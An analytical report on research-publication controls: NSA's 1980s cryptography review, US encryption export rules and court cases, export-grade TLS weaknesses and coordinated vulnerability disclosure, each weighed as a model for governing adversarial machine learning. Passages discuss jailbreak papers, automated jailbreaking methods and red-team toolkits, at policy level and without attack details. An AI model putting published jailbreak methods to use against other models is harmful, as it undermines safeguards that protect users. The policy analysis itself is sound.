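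The agency was not satisfied either. It worried about the precedent and about reviewing papers at the same time as the journals. It mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would be published, and it expected this to become more likely as companies drew more researchers into the field. A voluntary scheme is weakest against this kind of paper, since researchers who make a breakthrough have the most to gain from publishing it.

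Accounts differ on how long the scheme lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as a two-year experiment that was still in effect, had led to only a few requests for changes and seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect on research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Perhaps nobody formally ended it and authors stopped taking part. By August 1989 people were openly ignoring the government's wishes. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites a *New York Times* report from that month about a paper on codes sent out despite US objections. In the report, Davida accused NSA of having "bullied the academic community".

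### Funding, standards and the harm that NSA feared

While the review scheme was running, NSA also relied on two other forms of influence, the first of which was research funding. Inman got the Office of Naval Research to commit to coordinating its grants with NSA, and NSA started its own program of unclassified grants, which made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year. Funding agencies often do not have to explain why they reject a proposal, so the effect on research is hard to measure.

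The second was technical standards, where NSA's involvement had begun before the dispute over papers. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government issued in 1977 and banks widely adopted, was based on an IBM design. NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, which cut the number of possible keys an eavesdropper would have to search by a factor of 256. In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". He later acknowledged that the agency had wanted encryption good enough to stop a company's competitors but not a country that made a dedicated effort. But the National Research Council notes that some of NSA's other changes appear to have protected the standard against a form of attack that few people then knew about.

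Standards affect what people install, regardless of what they have read. Companies hesitated to build in algorithms outside the national standards because these were harder to deploy and less likely to sell. Corrigan-Gibbs considers this influence particularly effective at limiting what NSA saw as the risks of public cryptography.

Inman later concluded that the harm had been less dramatic than he expected. Strong encryption became available, but "there was no demand for it" outside governments, so foreign communications stayed readable for longer than the agency had projected. By 2014 he was more worried about weak protection, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. He said that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could provide systems that protected companies' secrets as well as the government's. Hellman had made much the same case in 1977, when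 he warned Stanford's lawyer that poor commercial cryptography threatened national security.

This reassessment is more credible because it goes against Inman's earlier position. It does not prove that the controls were pointless, since NSA's influence on standards and the government's licensing of encryption exports may have helped keep demand low. Hellman has also had second thoughts, although he would still have done most of what he did. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had followed his ego in the dispute without working out what was right, and that the same reasoning could have led him to invent something as bad as nuclear weapons.

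### Whether the scheme would suit adversarial machine learning

Wallerstein identified three characteristics of cryptography that anyone copying the scheme would have to consider. The field was tiny, the reviewing agency was technically competent and used cryptography itself, and few papers would interfere with the agency's work. He added that other areas of science and technology lacked these characteristics.

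Cryptography in 1982 had a few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Adversarial machine learning is much larger. Zhang counted 1,162 papers cited in just 16 overviews of AI security, more than the cryptographers of 1982 would have published in eleven years. That total covers several years of work, but it leaves out every paper the overviews did not cite. Many attacks, such as the handwritten jailbreaks on forums, never become papers, so a reviewer who waited for journal manuscripts would miss much of what attackers use.

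The second condition holds only in part. NSA could recognize a dangerous paper because it did the same work in secret, and Inman claimed that the government had already examined every idea the public researchers had. Some public bodies have real expertise in attacks on AI, including the UK AI Security Institute, which develops jailbreaks itself. But whether an attack works on a closed model, and how quickly anyone can fix the flaw, often depends on safeguards that only the model's maker can inspect. The best-informed reviewer would then be a company with a commercial interest in keeping its failures quiet, so an appeal to independent experts would matter more than it did for NSA.

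Problem papers are probably more common in adversarial machine learning too, though nobody has measured this. NSA raised concerns about 4% of the papers it saw. In Zhang's count, 55% of the papers are about attacks, and a reviewer would have to look closely at most of those, even if many gave an attacker nothing new. If reviewers objected to only 4% of the whole collection, they would have about 50 papers to negotiate over instead of two.

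A narrower scheme that covered only universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models would come closer to the conditions of 1982. Few people can find such jailbreaks, and the models' developers are well placed to judge them. The scheme would still depend on authors being willing to submit their work, and it would do little for open-weight models.

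## US export controls on encryption software, from the 1990s to now

The NSA could only ask researchers to submit their papers, but the US government placed export controls on encryption products and software, listing them alongside weapons. Export controls require a government license to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreigners. The controls on encryption remained strict until 2000 and led to three lawsuits over whether publishing code is a form of speech. US officials later applied export controls to software for breaking into computers and, in June 2026, to an AI model, Claude Fable 5.

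### Licenses and weaker keys

Until the end of 1996, encryption software was on the State Department's US Munitions List, mainly because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) quotes a senior State Department official who argued that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to deny the government vital information.

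Weak encryption was easier to export. Under a 1992 deal between NSA and a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, products with 40-bit keys could pass export review in 7 or 15 days. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. Netscape therefore offered a US edition of its browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The international edition also had shorter RSA keys, 512 bits instead of the usual 1,024 or more. Getting the US edition was enough trouble that most people, even in the United States, ended up with the international one.

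In November 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. According to the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), exporters still needed a license for every destination except Canada, with some exceptions. For example, companies could export 56-bit software after a single review if they promised to develop products with key recovery, a feature that lets a third party retrieve the key. Clinton stated in the order that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information it contained, a distinction that later became central in court.

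The Commerce Department dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products in 1999. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with strong encryption after a one-time review and let people post public source code without a license. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) simplified exports further that October.

### Deemed exports and published information

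A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. (Today's rule does not count permanent residents as foreigners.) In the 1990s, a conversation or a look at a screen could count as a release, so a professor who showed an encryption program to a foreign student might have needed a license first. Posting encryption software on a website also counted as an export, unless whoever posted it took adequate precautions to stop people abroad from downloading it.

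Most published research is outside the export rules. The Commerce Department's licensing agency is now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its *§ 734.7 Published* applies the exclusion to unclassified technology or software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through an open library or a subscription that anyone can buy. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) extends it to drafts that researchers send to co-authors, journal editors or the organizers of open conferences.

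In the 1990s the government denied this exclusion to encryption software. President Clinton had determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. Printed matter stayed exempt, so anyone could export an encryption program printed in a book but needed a license to export the same program on a disk. The Northern District of California called the note that set out this distinction "intriguing if somewhat baffling".

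Public source code for encryption is now generally outside the rules, even if its author charges a royalty on products that others develop from it. BIS's current regulation requires the developer to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains to open-source developers that, to be outside the rules, their code must be publicly available and must either use standard, public cryptography or have an email notification on file. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) contains the most recent major revision of the encryption provisions. Separate BIS guidance still describes the email as a condition for all public encryption source code. The regulation takes precedence,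 but sending an email is so easy that a cautious developer may do it anyway.

If the Commerce Department required a license to export attack tools but kept the exclusion for published information, the effect would be perverse. A researcher could post a jailbreaking program on GitHub without a license, but might need one to send the same program privately to a foreign AI company that could fix the flaw. Researchers who share their jailbreak collections only on request would also lose the exclusion, because they restrict further distribution. The government could avoid this by denying the exclusion to attack tools, as it once did to encryption software, but researchers would then need a license to publish their code.

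### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted email and files. Others soon posted it on the internet, and copies spread abroad. PGP used keys far longer than those the government let companies export easily, and nobody had obtained an export license.

Federal investigators began a criminal inquiry in 1993 into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether giving the program to people in the United States who then put it online counted as an export.

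Supporters of PGP also used the exemption for print. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanning software could read easily. Volunteers in Europe later scanned printed copies of a newer version's code and assembled a working program from them, so no one exported the software electronically.

The investigation did not reverse the spread of PGP, but it may have deterred others. In the Bernstein case, the law professor Peter Junger declared that he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules.

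### Why Bernstein won, and why it settled little

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that the State Department controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reverse. He thought this was absurd because it was easy to build an encryption system from a hash function, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to show how. The program took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

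Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish his work, which eventually took three forms: an academic paper with equations, the source code, and instructions in English that restated the code step by step. The department replied that he needed a license for all three. In June 1995, after he sued, it clarified that it was restricting the code and the instructions but not the paper.

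The State Department let Bernstein explain his idea, but not give people steps they could carry out without understanding it, whether those steps were in English or a programming language. It also treated code as a munition even when an essential component was missing, which suggests that a researcher could not have avoided the rule by leaving out part of a program.

The district court ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, treated source code as a form of expression. She reasoned that people write it partly for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program translates it. Cryptographers used it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could directly control a machine.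 Fletcher replied that on this view "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" would overwhelm any constitutional protection.

The panel then found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they could speak. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. Under a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, they can be lawful if the government meets three conditions:

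1. It decides within a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant can get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor has to go to court to suppress the speech, and has to prove its case there.

The encryption rules did not meet these requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline after a referral. Courts could not review a refusal. The only standard was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard the Ninth Circuit called "little better than no constraint at all".

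Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to convey ideas, but argued that most people want encryption code so they can encrypt data. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, without striking them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

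The majority stressed that it was not ruling that all software is expressive, so its objection to the licensing procedure is easier to apply elsewhere than its view of code. It also did not rule out every licensing scheme, and one with deadlines, clear criteria and court review might have satisfied it. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers had reached much the same conclusion about prepublication review.

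In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and ordered a new hearing before a larger group of judges. The government loosened the rules a few months later, and the larger group never decided the issue. Bernstein challenged the revised rules, but in October 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a "concrete threat". Advocates often cite the case for the principle that code is speech, but no court has to follow the 1999 opinion.

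### Karn and Junger

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn tested whether the State Department treated printed code differently from code on a disk. He asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers, and the department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. It then ruled that a disk with the same code was a munition, partly because each program was in its own file and easy to compile. Karn sued, but in 1996 a federal court in Washington ruled against him. The court assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating it for reasons unrelated to its content. It also refused to review the decision to classify the disk as a munition. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls, and the 2000 rules then made it moot.

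Junger wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export his textbook without a license but not most of his programs. In 1998 a district court in Ohio ruled for the government, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in April 2000 in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The rules had changed by then, and the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether they were lawful.

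*Junger* is a more solid precedent than *Bernstein*, but its holding is more limited. A researcher who publishes attack code can cite it to make a constitutional argument, but that argument may not win.

### An attack paper released with its code

If the government applied the 1996 encryption rules to adversarial machine learning, a researcher could publish a paper explaining an automated jailbreaking method in full. Posting the code on GitHub would require a license. An appendix with step-by-step instructions might also require one, if officials treated the instructions like Bernstein's. Printing the code in a book would probably be legal.

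Restricting only the code would slow down less skilled attackers and leave experts free to discuss the idea, because code mostly helps people who could not have written it themselves. But the benefit depends on how much work it takes to turn a paper into a program. In the 1990s, PGP's supporters had to scan its source code from a printed book and correct the errors. Researchers have since built an AI system that turns published jailbreak papers into working attacks, so withholding the code now delays attackers much less.

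Nelson's argument about function would apply more strongly to a polished toolkit such as garak than to a short script that accompanies a paper. Few people download such a toolkit to read its source code, while the script may be the clearest statement of what the researcher did. Courts that followed *Junger* might therefore give the government more room to regulate the toolkit, even though defenders rely on it more.

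Jailbreak prompts fit the distinction worst of all, because a prompt is both ordinary language that anyone can read and a working attack. A printed paper that quotes one in full gives the reader everything a file would. The Ninth Circuit anticipated a similar problem in 1999, when it observed that computers would soon respond directly to spoken commands. It argued that this should not give the government unlimited power to restrain speech in advance. That is a good reason not to treat every prompt as part of a machine rather than as speech, but it doesn't settle whether the government could restrict a small class of especially dangerous prompts.

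### The weaknesses left in web servers

Some of the harm from the encryption rules appeared only after the government had relaxed them. Browsers and web servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, formerly SSL, and begin each connection by agreeing on an encryption method. To comply with the export rules, the protocol's designers in the 1990s included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods. Many servers still offered these methods 15 years later for compatibility. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), people had believed that almost no servers still offered them.

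Researchers disclosed three resulting weaknesses in about a year:

- FREAK, in March 2015, let an attacker who could intercept a connection force some browsers to accept a 512-bit RSA key. Breaking such a key cost about $100, according to Adrian, in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*.
- Logjam, in May 2015, did something similar with Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. After a week of preparatory computing, researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.
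- DROWN, in March 2016, used servers' support for SSLv2, an obsolete protocol with 40-bit export keys, to decrypt connections made with modern versions of TLS. One such attack took less than eight hours and cost $440 in rented computing.

The shares in the table come from internet-wide scans. The figures for FREAK are from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), those for Logjam are from *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, and those for DROWN are from *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016). The Alexa list ranked the million most popular websites, and a browser-trusted certificate is a digital identity document that browsers accept without a warning.

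| Weakness | HTTPS sites in the Alexa top million | HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates | All HTTPS servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% of about 14 million | 26.3% |
| Logjam | 8.4% of 539,000 | 4.9% of 14.3 million | not available |
| DROWN | 25% of 611,000 | 22% of 17.5 million | 33% of 34.7 million |

For Logjam, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* also gives 3.4% for browser-trusted servers, without explaining the difference. The percentages for the three weaknesses can't be added, because one server could have more than one weakness.

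The choice of base matters most for FREAK, which put more than a third of browser-trusted servers at risk but less than a tenth of the popular sites. According to *Attack of the week*, most of the servers behind the larger figure belonged to content delivery networks, which deliver web pages for many sites. A few companies could therefore fix many servers at once, which may help explain why the share fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in a week. By March 2016 it was 1.8%. DROWN was harder to fix because the obsolete software was often on a different machine from the website it endangered. The share of all HTTPS servers at risk fell only from 33% to 28% in the first 25 days.

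These figures count vulnerable servers, whether or not anyone exploited them. Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that probably nobody had used any of the three attacks, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. He expected the danger to grow as computing became cheaper.

The export rules were only one cause of FREAK and DROWN. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol. This is plausible, but the attack also needed a bug in the browser and a server whose operator had left the weak option on. DROWN relied on flaws in SSLv2 and on operators who used the same key for several services. Although 33% of HTTPS servers were at risk, only 17% supported SSLv2 directly. The other 16% shared a key with a server that did.

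The closest equivalent for attack tools would be a rule that made American companies give foreigners a weaker edition of PyRIT or garak. Developers abroad would test their models against weaker attacks and miss flaws that the full edition would find. Americans who used those models would be exposed too, as were the many Americans who used Netscape's international edition.

### What the government gained

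The strongest argument for the controls is that delaying the spread of strong encryption was valuable in itself. The State Department official quoted in *Bernstein* listed foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers among the people who used encryption to hide their communications. While such people used weak encryption or none, the NSA could read more of what they wrote.

Most people keep whatever encryption their software comes with, so the controls could matter even if, as critics replied, anyone could get strong encryption abroad or download PGP. The popularity of Netscape's weaker edition suggests that the controls did affect what people used, as does former NSA director Bobby Inman's recollection that foreign communications stayed readable for longer than the agency had projected. The controls also left ordinary Americans less secure, because the weak encryption that NSA could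 read protected their purchases and messages.

The best outside judgment from the period came from the National Research Council in 1996. Thirteen of its committee's 16 members had security clearances, so they could examine the secret evidence that NSA had been unable to show the 1980 study group. The committee recommended relaxing the controls progressively but not abolishing them. It evidently thought the controls still had some intelligence value, but not enough to justify keeping them as strict as they were.

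There is no public figure for how much intelligence the controls produced, so nobody outside the government can properly weigh it against the harm. The FREAK, Logjam and DROWN attacks are good evidence that the rules had harmful effects that the officials who wrote them did not foresee, but weaker evidence that the rules did more harm than good, because the attacks have no known victims and the benefits of the rules came years earlier.

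Requiring a license for attack tools would probably achieve less than the encryption controls did. Those controls worked best against people who made no effort over security and used whatever software was on their computers. People who look for a tool to jailbreak a chatbot have already decided to make an effort, and many of them would also make the effort to find an unlicensed copy.

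## How software vulnerabilities came to be disclosed

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software seldom need a license to publish it. Most follow the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which they warn the software's maker first and publish after a fix or an agreed time. The custom settled after about 25 years of argument, and AI companies now use versions of it for jailbreaks. Economists have enough data on coordinated disclosure to measure some of its effects, which is not the case for NSA's review of cryptography papers.

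### From the Morris worm to a deadline

On November 2, 1988, researchers at Cornell University noticed an unknown program copying itself from computer to computer. The Morris worm, named after the graduate student who wrote it, exploited four weaknesses. It clogged the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two scientists at DARPA led the response for three days and then proposed a permanent team. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* recounts that the Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University on November 14. William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, recalled that they wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

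The team, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), became a go-between for people who found flaws and companies that could fix them. Sridhar, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, traced its work through 434,000 emails sent since 1993. In its early years CERT/CC generally kept quiet about a flaw until the maker had a fix, and critics complained that this gave makers no reason to hurry. From 1993, supporters of full disclosure posted their findings on Bugtraq, a public mailing list, often before a patch existed. They sometimes included an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer.

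In October 2000 CERT/CC took a position between the two, announcing that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch (CERT/CC 2000). It would not distribute exploits, because in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, and later if the fix meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It chose to publish unfixed flaws because researchers without a responsible outlet often felt they had to go public themselves to force the maker to act. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that the policy might end a fight that had lasted more than a decade.

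### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up a team called Project Zero in 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Google's researchers had spent more than a decade letting makers choose when to publish. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months under that approach, and some flaws never got one. The new team gave every maker 90 days and then published, whether or not a fix existed. (Project Zero uses "coordinated disclosure" only for the older practice, but most people now use the term for both.)

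The choice of 90 days was a compromise. Google (2015) compared it with CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers. It argued that attackers invest much more in finding flaws than defenders do, so advanced attackers often already know about a serious flaw in a popular product. Project Zero has since changed the details several times:

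| Year | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The maker gets up to 14 more days if it has scheduled a fix | Some monthly updates fell just after the deadline |
| 2020 | Details stay private for the full 90 days, even if the fix comes early | Makers have time for a thorough fix and users have time to install it |
| 2021 | Details appear 30 days after a fix that comes within the 90 days | Makers that fix a flaw quickly no longer wait until day 90 |
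| 2025 | Project Zero announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw | Companies that build on the product can prepare |

Project Zero's 2020 change, reported in ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, separated the date of publication from the date of the fix. Its 2025 change addresses a delay that the deadlines had not covered. Willis (2025), announcing the change for Project Zero, explained that a chip company may finish a fix long before phone makers include it in their own updates. Phone owners remain at risk until then.

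### One disclosure from start to finish

Suppose that a Project Zero researcher finds a flaw in the software that controls a graphics chip, which several phone makers use.

1. Report. On day 0, the researcher sends the chip company a technical description and states the deadline. Within about a week, Project Zero publicly lists the company, the product and the date, but no technical details.
2. Confirmation. The company checks that the flaw is real and decides how serious it is. If it says it will not fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of that response.
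3. Embargo. Project Zero normally refuses to tell anyone else, even organizations that the flaw affects, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes.
4. Fix. The company releases a patch, say on day 47. The phone makers still have to add it to their updates, and owners have to install those.
5. Identifier. The flaw receives a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell which flaw a patch or a warning refers to.
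6. Advisory. The company announces the flaw and the patch. Project Zero publishes its full report on day 77, which is 30 days after the fix.

Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw on day 90 if the company does nothing, or on day 120 if a fix arrives in the 14-day grace period. The policy cuts the 90 days to seven when attackers are already using the flaw. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors from several companies. A researcher who cannot get an answer from a company can take the flaw to CERT/CC.

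Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm, for two reasons. First, a patch usually arrives soon after the vendor misses the deadline. Second, a typical report describes only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have used another flaw instead. The team gives no attack figures to support this, but it reports that attackers prefer flaws that need little further work.

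### Paying for reports

Some companies also pay people to report flaws. In 1995 Netscape offered money for reports of flaws in its browser, and such programs, called bug bounties, later spread through the industry. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) notes that malicious buyers almost always pay more than the software's maker. A bounty therefore mainly attracts people who would rather not sell to criminals or who want public credit. The paper also describes a 2013 study of the Firefox and Chrome browsers, which found that the companies' own staff reported most flaws. By 2012, however, outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical flaws than Google's staff were.

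Buying software flaws is worth more to a company when attackers often find the same ones, because each purchase is then likely to take away a flaw they could use. If attackers rarely find the same flaws, the company is buying a few out of a very large supply, and attackers can carry on using the others.

### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

Makers usually meet Project Zero's deadline. By July 2025 they had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. Of the 1,927 flaws since the 14-day grace period began, makers fixed 84.5% within the original 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, which brought the total to 96.9%. An early Google figure, that makers had fixed 95% of recent flaws within 90 days, is less informative. It covered only flaws that Project Zero had reported and makers had fixed between October 2014 and February 2015, so the slowest fixes had little chance of being counted.

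Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list updated on November 3, 2026, gives fix times for 57 of that year's reports, with a median of 42 days. The developers of FreeType, an open-source font library, took at most four days, while the makers of graphics drivers took 84 to 101. Six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. Only 11 of the 57 entries include a date when the fix is known to have reached a user's device, so the delay that Willis described remains hard to measure.

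Google believes its deadlines caused much of the improvement. It reports that one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled how often it released security updates. But makers may have improved for other reasons, and Google had no comparison group without a deadline.

The economists Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang studied with several colleagues how disclosure affects patching. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites an earlier study by members of the group, which found that disclosure led software makers to release patches sooner. It also cites evidence that companies lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products, which would give them a motive to hurry. In a theoretical model, Arora, Telang and another colleague found that an authority could use a deadline to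 make the company work faster, so neither secrecy nor instant publication was best. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* develops this idea in a model where a planner chooses the protected period before disclosure and the maker's patching depends on that choice.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016) reanalyzed the patching data, and its results show how hard it is to isolate the effect of public disclosure. In the raw figures, makers fixed publicly disclosed flaws more slowly than privately reported ones, possibly because researchers reported the worst flaws privately and makers dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that patches took 35% longer when disclosure was private, or 63% longer in an improved model. However, it gives private disclosure a positive coefficient,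 which in this kind of model means an earlier patch. Either the post describes the variable the wrong way round or its conclusion is backwards, so it is not much help in deciding whether public disclosure speeds up patching.

### Whether disclosure brings attacks

To measure attacks, Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in is an attack. They took nine samples of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws, of which some were secret at the time, some were public without a patch, and some had a patch. The table shows how the number of attacks per computer per day changed, first in a simple before-and-after comparison and then in a regression that gave each flaw its own baseline.

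| Event | Simple comparison | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The maker patches a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| The maker patches a secret flaw | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Results from both methods suggest that publication brings more attacks, but they conflict on whether patching a known flaw reduces them. A third model, which allowed for changes over time, produced an estimate that patching prevented about 31 attacks per day. That number is hard to take literally, since the honeypots recorded less than one attack per flaw per day on average. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few popular ones could strongly influence the results.

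The first attack came an average of 40 days after a vulnerability was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn about the flaw from the patch. Project Zero has seen the same thing. It waits 30 days after a fix to publish technical details, but this only partly solves the problem, because anyone can study the patch as soon as it is released.

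Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organization, and these data are more than twenty years old. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later comparison of full and limited disclosure, also found that full disclosure made a first attack more likely and increased the spread of attacks among possible targets. Publishing everything at once therefore causes harm, even if the attacks end sooner.

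### How long a flaw stays secret

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often someone else finds a secret flaw, and their answers differ considerably.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, draws on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws, meaning flaws without a public fix. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and the public still did not know about more than half of the flaws. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last.

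Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. If two people had independently found one of ten reported flaws, the rediscovery rate was 10%.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200, from a private collection | More than 2,600, from makers' records |
| What counts | Someone else finds the flaw and makes it public | Someone else reports the flaw before it becomes public |
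| Rediscovery | Under 1% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year | 12.7% overall, from 3.4% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

The two studies measured different things. Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that RAND's figure is the chance that flaws in a collection like an intelligence agency's become public. It leaves out cases where someone else finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what critics of government stockpiles worry about most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that RAND's collection is small and may be unusual.

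Makers' records have the opposite bias. They contain only flaws that somebody found and chose to report, in products that many people search, and these are probably easier to find than the ones professionals collect for break-ins. The count of duplicates also ends when a flaw becomes public, because nobody then has much reason to report it again. The method is also sensitive to errors. The first version of the study put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, but the researchers corrected the figures after discovering that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

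Herr and colleagues' figures are more relevant to deciding how long to keep a reported flaw quiet. In their first version, a second person had found 19% of Android flaws within 90 days, and they found no errors when they rechecked the Android data. At that rate, a second person would find the flaw during nearly one in five 90-day embargoes, though the second finders in these cases also reported the flaws to Google.

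### When governments require reports

Some governments have replaced parts of this voluntary system with law. China's rules on security flaws in network products took effect on September 1, 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not share details of an unpublished flaw with any foreign organization or person except the maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, whose staff had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The staff had told the software's developers abroad but had not promptly told the ministry.

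The Chinese rules also forbid publishing or supplying tools made specifically to endanger networks by exploiting flaws. This is one of the few direct bans on releasing attack tools, but it depends on the tool's purpose. The developers of a dual-use scanner could argue that they made it for testing, and officials would have to decide whether to believe them.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning this, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The act leaves researchers free to choose when they publish. It mainly covers hardware and software products, so it generally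 doesn't cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website.

Both laws give officials information about flaws that users may not yet be able to fix, and dozens of security experts objected to the European plan in 2023 for that reason. A government could use the reports for its own hacking, or a spy could steal them. The danger is greater under China's rules, which cover flaws that no attacker has found. The European rules cover flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so a leak would reveal less.

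### The strain from AI-found flaws

In 2017 people did most of the searching for software flaws, with help from automatic tools. On April 28, 2026, the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley wrote to oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software, that his projects were receiving an almost endless stream of AI-assisted reports. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. He also worried that AI services might train on a confidential report and later reveal its contents to someone else.

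Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed with Stanley's first point. A model that finds a flaw for a defender will probably find it for an attacker who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaw as already public. Bachmeyer would also forbid using online AI services to write patches during an embargo, because attackers would have good reason to break into services that held so many unpublished flaws. Bachmeyer would allow models that run on a maintainer's own computer.

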